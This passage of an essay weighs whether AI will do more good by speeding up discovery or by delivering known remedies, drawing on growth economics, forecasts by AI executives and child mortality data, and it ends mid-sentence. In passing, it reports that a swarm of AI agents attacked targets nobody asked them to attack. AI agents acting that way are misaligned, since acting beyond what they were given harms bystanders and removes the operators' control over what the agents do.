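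He accepts that AI will spread slowly in some places, but thinks this will "merely buy us time". He says many of its effects on society may come a few years after the technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to take decades.

Amodei has changed his mind about the speed of AI development. In January 2026 he called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but in September he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Mark (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, quotes the essay's opening, where Amodei says he works on AI because of the good it could do. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes the essay as a real reversal. Amodei's reasons were that AI systems now help to build their successors and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an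 explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that in November Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. Going slower would delay powerful AI, and therefore the start of his five to ten years.

In a recent clip quoted in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), Amodei leaves out that starting point and says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that the words come from a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's first public sale of shares. It also notes that the 2024 timeline was conditional and set different goals for the four diseases. For Alzheimer's, Amodei had expected prevention and warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse.

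A sales video is weak evidence of what its speaker expects. In 2024 Amodei said that he rarely discussed AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He was more careful after the shares began trading. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said, "At this point, all we have are early results," and added that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

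### Hassabis and Altman

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions open up whole branches of research. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", and that designing a drug might take months or even weeks instead of years. Patients would still have to wait for trials after the drug was designed.

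Altman's claims are broader. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". That prediction came true in mathematics. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, cites an AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. He also remarks on how little daily life has changed. But a mathematical proof doesn't solve practical problems by itself, so the lack of change tells us little about what a run of similar results in medicine would do.

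Altman wrote that intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen", have long limited human progress. He added that with plenty of both "(and good governance)", people could in theory have anything else. Klein and others who stress political will would say that governance is most of the problem.

### Why one idea can outweigh a great deal of labour

All three men rely on the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. The economist Paul Romer made this feature central to the theory of growth in a 1990 paper. A nurse who is treating one child cannot treat another at the same moment, and a sachet of salts is gone once someone has drunk it, but any number of people can follow the recipe for the salts at once.

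Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a health agency has 1,000 trained people to assign. If they become health workers, each prevents two deaths a year, or 2,000 a year in total. If they become researchers, they prevent none for ten years and then discover a drug that prevents a tenth of the deaths, or 10,000 a year. The health workers would have prevented 20,000 deaths by the time the drug is discovered, but the drug then prevents 8,000 more a year than they do, so the researchers' total overtakes theirs after 12.5 years. If the disease were ten times as common, the health workers would still prevent 2,000 deaths a year, but the drug would prevent 100,000.

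The result depends on the generous assumptions that everyone receives the drug and that the research succeeds. If only 40 per cent of patients receive the drug, it prevents 4,000 deaths a year, and the researchers need 20 years to catch up with the health workers. If the research also has only a one in ten chance of success, it prevents an average of 400 deaths a year, and the health workers always do more good.

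A non-rival idea is still not free to use. Anyone may copy the recipe for rehydration salts, but each child needs a sachet, clean water and an adult who knows what to do. A patent can also stop people from using an idea, even though their use would take nothing away from anyone else.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If each new idea takes more work than the last, a tenfold increase in talent will not bring a tenfold increase in discoveries for long. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, tested this with a simple equation:

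growth = number of researchers × research productivity.

They found that the number of researchers has risen steeply while their productivity has fallen. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s, which halves it roughly every 14 years. For new drugs, it has fallen by about 3.5 per cent a year since 1970. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews these findings alongside evidence from other papers and describes the same pattern across varied fields.

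This is a serious problem for Amodei's forecast, because scientists who made a century's worth of discoveries in a decade would also use up a century's worth of the easier ones. Suppose the difficulty depends on how much people have already found, and take the figure for drugs. After a century of progress at today's rate, each researcher would be

0.965¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1/35

as productive as today. Progress at ten times today's speed would by then take 350 times today's research effort. For 50 years of progress in five, the figure is about 60 times.

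The usual reply is that AI can add researchers. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, as Noahpinion points out, but people can add AI workers by building more data centres. Suppose five million copies of Amodei's powerful AI join a million human medical researchers. At 10 times human speed, the copies would add 50 times today's research effort, and at 100 times human speed they would add 500 times. Those figures are close to what the forecast requires, so the decline in research productivity does not refute it. But the calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, and that the copies would not all pursue the same few ideas, which Narayanan says human AI researchers tend to do.

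Some people doubt that greater intelligence would help much, even if it were plentiful. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further improvements are tiny once the ball is nearly round. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict about elections. Smith accepts that this may be true of the kinds of thinking humans do best, but suggests that the world may contain many patterns that machines could use even though they are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Language seems to be one. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind conversation and never found them, yet language models now converse fluently. Protein folding may be another. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than decades of physics-based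 models did, though nobody can write down the rule it follows.

The investor Clifford Sosin objects, in the same post, that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new facts. Amodei anticipated this objection. The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new instruments. That answers Sosin in principle, but it makes the forecast depend on how many experiments the world's laboratories can run, as well as on how clever the AI is.

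## The view that AI's main effect will come from doing ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI will matter most by doing nearly every kind of paid work, including the work that research depends on, such as building laboratories, making equipment and looking after patients in trials. They call this broad automation, and they made the case for it in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They later started Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI companies train their models, and its long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy", so Erdil and Barnett, like Amodei, have a commercial interest in their conclusion.

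They accept that an AI system that did only R&D would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they deny that R&D would be the best use of it.

### Where American growth came from

Their argument starts from growth accounting, which splits growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, into three parts: TFP growth, capital deepening, and a small contribution from a more educated and experienced workforce. Capital deepening means that each worker has more equipment. Bob's trench-digging firm, with its excavator, is a pure case.

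For the United States between 1988 and 2022, the figures that Erdil and Barnett use come to roughly this:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| R&D paid for by private firms | 0.2 |
| R&D paid for by government | 0.2 |
| Other TFP growth | 0.4 |
| Capital deepening and a more skilled workforce | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.9 |

The total, the TFP figures and the estimate for private R&D come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Government pays for only about a quarter of American R&D, but its research may benefit other people more than private research does. Erdil and Barnett rely on a 2023 estimate by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that public R&D accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth. By that estimate, all R&D contributes 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Capital deepening contributes about half. The "other" TFP growth includes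 better management, skills learned on the job, and the spread of good methods between firms.

As a check, Erdil and Barnett compare these shares with US spending. Capital deepening accounts for about five times as much growth as private R&D, and the country invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. This match is weaker support than it looks, because firms decide how much research to do by what they will earn from it, and Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that most of the benefit of research goes to others. Spending could therefore follow the same pattern even if research were worth far more to society than equipment.

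### Why they would rather have workers than researchers

In the United States, 10 per cent more labour raises output by about 6 per cent, so the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for R&D at roughly a fifth of that, so 10 per cent more research raises output by only about 1 per cent. They add that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They advise anyone who wants to create economic value to automate whatever the economy pays most for.

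They also expect automation to fund further automation. If firms doubled their equipment today without adding workers, output would rise by only about a third (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). If machines could also do the workers' jobs, firms could double both equipment and labour, get double the output, and spend the extra on more machines. Since people and firms also get better at things by doing more of them, growth would speed up. Erdil and Barnett think it could reach ten times today's rate or more. Binder (2026) goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculating from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, compared with every 35 years at 2 per cent growth.

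On this view, the phrase "intelligence explosion", which many people use for a sudden leap in AI's abilities, leaves out most of what would happen. Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that using the phrase was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

The elasticities compare equal percentages, however, and 10 per cent more labour takes about 20 times as many workers as 10 per cent more research. Consider an economy with 100 ordinary workers and 5 researchers. Its owners add machine workers that are as good as people, and put them all into ordinary jobs or all into research, while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by the following amounts:

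| Machine workers added | All in ordinary jobs | All in research (elasticity 0.12) | All in research (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The 0.12 is Erdil and Barnett's own estimate. They calculate the 0.3 from Bloom and colleagues, who assume that research drives all TFP growth, an assumption Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. With either number, the first few machine workers do more good in research. Ordinary work becomes more useful once there is about one machine per person if the number is 0.12, but only at around 20 machines per person if it is 0.3.

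These calculations favour research in some ways, because they ignore the years that research takes to produce benefits and the equipment that 10,000 extra researchers would need. Nobody has data on a research workforce that grew 2,000-fold. But the calculations suggest that Erdil and Barnett's conclusion holds better when machine labour is abundant than when it is scarce. Their forecast of where AI will be used is more likely to be right, because companies capture little of the benefit of research and so will mostly buy AI for ordinary jobs, even when society would gain more from using it in laboratories.

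### Machine labour and known solutions

Erdil and Barnett write about growth and say little about health campaigns or clean energy. Their argument is still about execution, because execution is mostly labour. Somebody has to build a clinic, staff it, drive the supplies there and keep the records. A country with plenty of machine workers could do all of this to deliver remedies that already exist.

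Klein, Jacobin and others who stress political will assume that AI supplies only intelligence, whereas Erdil and Barnett expect it to do physical work too, once robots are good enough. If wages account for $80 of the earlier $100 health programme, and machines do the same work for a quarter of the price, the programme's cost falls to $40, which is less than the $60 at which officials valued the result.

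Erdil and Barnett's view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than one might expect. They too think that jobs will disappear gradually, over "several years or decades", and Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But Narayanan expects people to move into radically different jobs, while Erdil and Barnett expect that machines will eventually do nearly all valuable work and growth will become explosive.

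The economist Tyler Cowen objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast that more intelligence makes the other bottlenecks in an economy matter more, which limits growth. This is a strong objection to automating only thinking. It applies less to broad automation, because machines would also do physical work, including making equipment and constructing buildings, though they would not supply land, planning permission or a patient's consent.

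Proponents of this view have a harder time explaining who would benefit. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the three founders of Mechanize predict that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps to below what a person needs to live, while most people become much richer from investments and government payments. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a "very conservative" estimate. Their example is Qatar, where citizens make up 6 per cent of the workforce and live well on the labour of migrants. They expect governments to share the wealth because rich countries already spend between 15 and 35 per cent of GDP on social programmes and because, in their view, the wealthy have only modest power over politics.

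That reassurance covers "citizens of high-income democracies". Most of the children who die for lack of rehydration salts live elsewhere. Taxes raised in California would pay for clinics in Chad only if American voters chose to send the money. Abundant machine labour would make such aid cheaper, but the salts are already cheap and still don't reach every child who needs them.

### What the growth accounts can miss

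Growth accountants count an excavator as capital, but somebody had to invent the excavator. If invention had stopped in 1988, firms would have bought more 1988 machines for a while and then slowed down, since a second excavator is of little use to a crew of two. In the standard textbook model, capital per worker keeps growing in the long run only because TFP does. With a labour share of 0.6, each point of TFP growth eventually brings 1/0.6, or about 1.67, points of growth in output per hour. R&D's contribution then becomes

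0.4 × 1.67 ≈ 0.67 points a year,

which is about 35 per cent of the total instead of 21 per cent. This correction is large, but it still leaves R&D responsible for well under half of growth.

R&D is also narrower than technological progress. A machinist who finds a quicker way to set up a lathe has made a discovery, though no R&D budget paid for it. Some of the "other" TFP growth comes from discoveries like this, and some comes from firms copying what better firms already do. If all TFP growth came from discovery, the same correction would give 0.8 × 1.67 ≈ 1.33 points, or 70 per cent of the total. So, on these figures, discovery's share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds. The figures support Erdil and Barnett's claim about formal R&D, but they don't show how much growth depends on new ideas of every kind.

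In Epoch AI's essay, Erdil and Barnett respond to the objection that growth accounting underestimates R&D's contribution. They think this is possible but doubt that R&D could explain most growth in total factor productivity (TFP), because TFP varies so much between places and periods for other reasons. For example, firms in every country can use published science, but some countries use it far better than others. Erdil and Barnett also say that new technology is essential to long-run growth, but they think developing it depends heavily on people outside research, who build the infrastructure that experiments need. They expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing this other work, even after it can do all R&D.

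Someone who cares about Alzheimer's disease may also object that GDP is the wrong measure. Suppose ten million people take a preventive pill that costs $1,000 a year. The pills add $10 billion a year to GDP, but GDP may still fall if families then hire fewer carers. If each person would have given up $50,000 a year to stay well, the pill is worth $500 billion a year to them. Real GDP, which statisticians adjust for price changes, is a poor measure of things that did not exist before. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, even told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity".

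The objection is right about GDP, but it does not favour discovery over execution, because saving a child with a cheap sachet of rehydration salts also adds almost nothing to GDP. Erdil and Barnett would reply that automation brings cures too. In *Life after work*, they expect medicine to cure chronic diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. The order in which machines take over different kinds of work then matters, because a 70-year-old patient may not live long enough to benefit if the whole economy has to change first.

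### Whether ordinary jobs go first

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs, such as those of shop workers, estate agents and IT staff, before it can fully take over research. They argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. They went through an official American list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing grant applications. It was enough for only one of the five most important tasks. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results.

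The exercise shows that research is hard to automate, but the prediction also depends on ordinary jobs being easier to automate, and Erdil and Barnett did not apply the same test to shop workers or nurses. Many ordinary jobs require manual work and physical presence at least as much as laboratory work does. There are also reasons to expect some research to be automated early. Unlike surgery, a research programme can tolerate a hundred bad ideas if it produces one good one. Researchers are expensive to employ, so they are worth replacing even with costly machines. AI developers also know their own research better than other people's jobs.

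The last point matters most to people who expect AI to improve itself. If AI systems could do AI research, better systems might design still better ones on the same computers, and the results could spread to every other field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to transform AI research first and other fields afterwards. Patel thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

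Erdil and Barnett answer that research needs experiments as well as thought, and that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. They point to American manufacturing, where economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that the scarcer input eventually sets a ceiling. If thinking and experiments combined in the same way and mattered equally, then even unlimited thinking, with no more experiments than today, would multiply research output by at most

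2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.

People or machines would have to build more chips, power stations and laboratories to get past the ceiling, and building these is ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research, and that a value of 1 or more would remove the ceiling.

### The evidence from 2026

AI companies' income gives some support to the claim that the money in AI will come from work other than research. In 2025 most of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, and most of Anthropic's came from businesses, which used its models above all for programming. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the companies that make AI models accounted for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

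Programming, though, is hard to classify as either ordinary work or R&D. Writing a booking system for a hotel is ordinary work by the OECD's definition of R&D, since it applies what people already know. Yet software companies usually report their engineers' pay as R&D, and programmers at AI companies do carry out research. The founders of Mechanize themselves chose to begin with programming, which is highly paid and requires no manual work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that models still fell far short of replacing an engineer. The work is still valuable to AI companies. In August 2026, Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, then a firm of about 35 people, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026).

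The largest economic effect of AI so far comes from building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the computers inside them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that spending will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would make this boom bigger, relative to the economy, than those in canals, railways or electrification.

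Much less of that reaches American GDP than one might think. Jason Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra went on imports, mostly of computers. That left

1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

of additional GDP. The rise in share prices that came with the boom made people richer and more willing to spend, and with it the total effect was about 0.6 per cent. Furman also warns that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back other building, such as housing.

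All of these are effects of spending on AI, and they would look the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Evidence that machines are doing ordinary work well has to come from productivity and jobs. Furman left productivity gains out of the estimate and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Other researchers disagree about how to read those signs. American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. But total factor productivity (TFP) grew by just 0.07 per cent once economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had adjusted for firms working their existing staff and machines harder. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas takes a large upward revision to the official data in March 2026 as a sign that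 AI's gains have begun to show. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. One year of TFP data is too noisy to settle the matter, but neither growth figure is yet close to the 5 per cent a year by which productivity grew in American factories in the 1920s.

Effects on jobs are small too. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that it has affected some people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had written that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms,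 who said AI was already raising productivity. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. One would expect the opposite if firms were mostly using AI to replace staff.

Erdil and Barnett's predicted order therefore looks doubtful for work that people do on a computer. AI has already proved major theorems, but the waves of job losses they expected before any great acceleration in science have not arrived. However, their prediction was about AI taking over research entirely, which it has not done, least of all in laboratories. It has not fully taken over the office jobs they expected to go first, either. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a system like GPT-6 cannot do all white-collar work, because today's models lack basic abilities to learn on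 the job.

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still doubts that AI research alone will transform the world, but with less confidence than readers of the 2025 essay might assume. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself explosively on existing computers within three years. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. If diarrhoea keeps killing small children at its present rate, about six million more will die of it by 2040.

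## How much illness and death known treatments could prevent

Diarrhoea accounts for fewer than one in ten deaths of small children, so the case for better execution has to hold for the other causes too. The United Nations report *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, about 2.3 million of them less than 28 days old. Most of these newborns died because they were born too early (36 per cent) or something went wrong during birth (21 per cent). Among the 2.6 million older children, the main causes of death were malaria (17 per cent), pneumonia (16 per cent) and diarrhoea (12 per cent). The diarrhoea figure comes to about 310,000 deaths, well below the 444,000 in WHO's 2024 fact sheet, which suggests how uncertain such counts are.

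According to WHO, proven, low-cost measures and access to good health care could prevent most of these deaths. That could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent. One way to find an upper limit is to look at places where nearly every child gets existing remedies. In Europe and Northern America, 5.2 children die for every 1,000 births, compared with 37.4 worldwide. At the lower rate, the world would have had about 0.7 million child deaths in 2024, or 86 per cent fewer.

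But those regions also have incubators, surgeons, clean water and a great deal of money, so that figure is a poor guide to what low-cost measures could do. UNICEF's *Key facts and findings* (2026) projects that if every country reached the average death rate of high-income countries, 9.9 million children would die between 2025 and 2030 instead of 27.3 million. That is a 64 per cent reduction, presumably smaller than 86 per cent because countries would need time to reach that rate.

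### How researchers arrived at 63 per cent

*How many child deaths can we prevent this year?* (Jones, Steketee and colleagues, The Lancet, 2003) concluded that cheap, existing remedies could prevent up to 63 per cent of child deaths in the countries where most of them occurred. It is the best-known estimate of what such remedies could do.

"How many child deaths can we prevent this year?", a 2003 paper in The Lancet, covered 42 countries where 9.7 million children died in 2000, 90 per cent of the world's child deaths. It listed 23 measures that poor countries could realistically provide to nearly everyone, from breastfeeding to antibiotics, and graded the evidence for each. It also reported how many mothers and children already received them. The measles vaccine reached 68 per cent, oral rehydration 20 per cent, and insecticide-treated bed nets only 2 per cent.

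For each country, they calculated how many deaths each measure would prevent if its coverage rose to 99 per cent, or 90 per cent for exclusive breastfeeding. The Lives Saved Tool, which came later, works in much the same way. Its formula, which appears in *Factors associated with the decline in under-five diarrhea mortality in India*, has a third factor besides coverage and effectiveness:

impact = change in coverage × effectiveness × affected fraction.

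The affected fraction is the share of deaths that the remedy could influence. Suppose 100,000 children die in a country, 30,000 of them from malaria, and bed nets prevent half the malaria deaths among children who sleep under them. Raising coverage from 2 to 99 per cent would prevent 0.97 × 0.5 × 30,000 = 14,550 deaths.

Adding up the results for all 23 measures gives about 9.6 million preventable deaths, which is nearly all the deaths that occurred. When Jones and colleagues counted each saved life only once, as the Lives Saved Tool does, the total fell to 6.0 million, or 63 per cent of deaths. It was 5.5 million, or 57 per cent, when they included only the measures with strong evidence.

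They considered this estimate conservative. It excluded vaccines against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, because researchers were still assessing these vaccines. It also excluded emergency care in childbirth, which many poor countries could not provide widely, and longer gaps between births, which might have cut child deaths by 19 per cent in India.

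The assumption of 99 per cent coverage, by contrast, tends to overstate how many deaths could be prevented. At least one of the 42 countries had already reached that level for the measles vaccine, but health workers can schedule vaccinations. A newborn with a blood infection needs someone to recognise the illness within hours, and only about 10 per cent of such babies were getting antibiotics. *Reducing child mortality*, a companion paper by Bryce, el Arifeen and colleagues (2003), reported that coverage of vaccination and of skilled help at birth had stalled or was falling in several of the poorest countries.

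Jones and colleagues concluded that there was "no need to wait for new vaccines, new drugs, or new technology", although they wanted research on all of these to continue.

### Research on new tools and research on delivery

To check how much research addresses the delivery of existing remedies, Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007), in *Current priorities in health research funding and lack of impact*, sorted research grants on child mortality into two groups. One group paid for creating or improving medical technology, and the other paid for studying how to deliver it and get people to use it. The money came from the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, the largest non-profit funders of health research, as Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues (2007) explain in *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*.

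New technology received 97 per cent of the grants. Leroy and colleagues estimated that it could reduce child deaths by 22 per cent, a third of what full use of existing technology could achieve. *Closing the know-do gap for child health* puts the reduction from existing technology at 63 per cent, the same as the 2003 estimate.

The 97 per cent is a share of the two funders' research grants. Governments spend far more on running clinics than these funders spend on research, so the finding shows that few researchers were studying delivery, not that the world was neglecting it. Comparing 22 with 63 per cent also favours existing technology, because 63 per cent could be reached only if nearly everyone received every remedy. The 22 per cent is the less certain figure, since it depends on how well technologies that did not yet exist would work.

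Tomlinson and colleagues had six South African specialists score 63 possible research projects on child deaths by their likely benefit. The specialists mostly agreed with Leroy and colleagues about delivery, and nine of their top ten projects were about delivering existing remedies better. For newborns, however, they had little confidence in the available remedies, and the projects they ranked highest were for new ones, such as a cheap, sturdy monitor for a baby's heartbeat during labour.

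The deadline also affects such rankings. For *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015* (Fontaine, Kosek and colleagues, 2009), experts scored 154 research questions about diarrhoea to find research that could save lives within about six years. Most vaccines take longer than that to develop. Only 4 of the 31 highest-scoring questions were about inventing something new, compared with 18 of the 31 lowest-scoring.

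### When a better drug does more good than better delivery

In *The Break-Even Point*, Woolf and Johnson (2005) worked out how good a new drug has to be before it saves more lives than giving the old one to everybody. Like the health planners, they multiplied efficacy by coverage:

deaths averted = deaths expected × efficacy × coverage.

Suppose a disease would kill 100,000 people a year without treatment, and a drug with 20 per cent efficacy reaches 60 per cent of patients. It averts 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 12,000 deaths. Giving it to everyone would avert 20,000. A new drug that reaches the same 60 per cent of patients has to avert more than 20,000 deaths to beat that, so its efficacy must exceed

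0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 33.3 per cent.

A better drug delivered at current coverage prevents more illness and death than full delivery of the old drug only if its efficacy is higher than the old drug's efficacy divided by coverage. The lower the coverage, the more effective the new drug has to be. If the old drug's efficacy is 20 per cent and coverage is 80 per cent, the new drug's efficacy would only have to exceed 25 per cent.

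Full coverage is rare, as Woolf and Johnson acknowledge. Suppose a determined effort could raise coverage from 60 per cent to 75 per cent. The old drug would then avert 15,000 deaths, and the new one would need an efficacy of only

0.2 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 25 per cent

to match it. In other words, the new drug has to be a quarter better instead of two-thirds better. Raising efficacy by a quarter does exactly as much good as raising coverage by a quarter.

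The first real example is aspirin, which prevents 23 per cent of non-fatal strokes among people who have already had a stroke or a brief warning attack. In the United States, only 58 per cent of eligible patients were getting aspirin or a similar drug. At that rate, aspirin would prevent 13,340 of every 100,000 expected strokes, while giving it to every eligible patient would prevent 23,000. For a new drug reaching the same 58 per cent of patients to prevent as many, it would need a break-even efficacy of about 40 per cent (23 ÷ 58), which is 74 per cent better than aspirin. Drug companies had tested two newer drugs, clopidogrel and ticlopidine, on nearly 23,000 people and found them only 10 to 12 per cent more effective than aspirin.

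This comparison probably understates the new drugs' efficacy, because trials usually report how many fewer events occur among patients on a new drug than among patients on the old one. Aspirin leaves 77,000 of the 100,000 strokes. If the newer drugs cut those by 10 to 12 per cent, their efficacy is about 31 or 32 per cent. That is still below 40 per cent, so giving aspirin to everyone would prevent more strokes. But if aspirin could realistically reach only 75 per cent of patients, the break-even efficacy would be about 30 per cent, and the newer drugs would prevent slightly more.

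Woolf and Johnson's case is stronger for statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent up to 24 per cent of deaths from coronary artery disease over five years. Doctors prescribed them to only a third of eligible patients. A new statin prescribed at the same rate would have had to prevent 72 per cent of deaths to save as many lives as giving the existing ones to every eligible patient. In one trial, researchers put a red reminder on the front of patients' charts. Doctors started or increased treatment for 94 per cent of those patients, compared with 10 per cent of patients without a reminder. Woolf and Johnson calculate that such reminders could save about seven times as many lives as a newer, stronger statin. Their calculation counts all of the 94 per cent as treated, but some patients stop taking pills that their doctor has prescribed.

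How much an improvement in efficacy or coverage is worth therefore varies greatly from one remedy to another. The following examples all start from 100,000 expected deaths:

| Efficacy | Coverage | Deaths averted now | Gain from 10 more points of coverage | Gain from 10 more points of efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 27,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

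When efficacy is higher than coverage, raising coverage by one percentage point does more good than raising efficacy by one point. The table leaves out cost, and the extra point of coverage may cost far less or far more than the extra point of efficacy. The formula also treats patients who miss out on the drug as similar to those who get it. If they are poorer and sicker, reaching them may save more lives than the formula predicts.

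### What has happened to child deaths since 2000

The years since 2003 are a test of the claim that the world did not need to wait for new technology. In 2000, 10.1 million children died before age five, more than twice as many as in 2024. About 130 million children were born in each of those years, so a drop in births does not explain the difference.

The child death rate fell more slowly than optimists had hoped. Governments had set a target of cutting it by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, and by 2000 it was already lower than in 1990. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine titled its 2003 press release for the Lancet estimate *Child deaths target could be achieved easily, but time is running out*. The rate fell by 54 per cent by 2015. A more pessimistic 2007 forecast, quoted by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, was further off, predicting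 a fall of only 27 per cent.

The results differ greatly by disease. The table compares the share of deaths that Jones and colleagues thought existing remedies could prevent with the fall in death rates that UNICEF reports:

| Cause of death | Preventable with the remedies of 2003 | Fall in death rate, 2000 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | 88% | 75% |
| Pneumonia | 65% | 58% |
| Malaria | 91% | 41% |
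| Complications during birth | 39% | 49% |
| Premature birth | 59% | 32% |

The columns are not fully comparable because the first covers 42 countries and the second the whole world, and the falls for diarrhoea and malaria exclude newborns. Still, diarrhoea and pneumonia deaths have fallen nearly as far as Jones and colleagues thought possible. Malaria deaths have fallen by less than half of what they estimated, even though better drugs arrived. WHO attributes this to conflict, climate shocks, invasive mosquitoes and drug resistance, among other things. Only deaths from complications during birth fell further than estimated, perhaps because Jones and colleagues counted just one remedy, reviving babies who do not breathe.

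New technology accounts for some of the fall in child deaths. The rotavirus and pneumococcal vaccines spread through poor countries after 2003, as did malaria treatments that combine artemisinin with a second drug. Published models of what saved children's lives mostly cover single countries, and they don't separate new remedies from old ones. *Reduction in child mortality in Ethiopia* attributes 44 per cent of the deaths averted in 2011 to better nutrition, clean water and sanitation, none of which were new. But in Mozambique, the newer malaria drugs were likely to save more additional children between 2015 and 2030 than any other measure, according to *Projecting the lives saved by continuing the historical scale-up*.

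A rough calculation for the whole world is possible. About 5.2 million fewer children died in 2024 than in 2000. Pneumococcal disease caused about one in ten child deaths around 2007, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. That would be about a million deaths in 2000. Rotavirus caused perhaps a third of the 2.1 million deaths from diarrhoea, or 0.7 million. If the vaccines now prevent half of both, they account for

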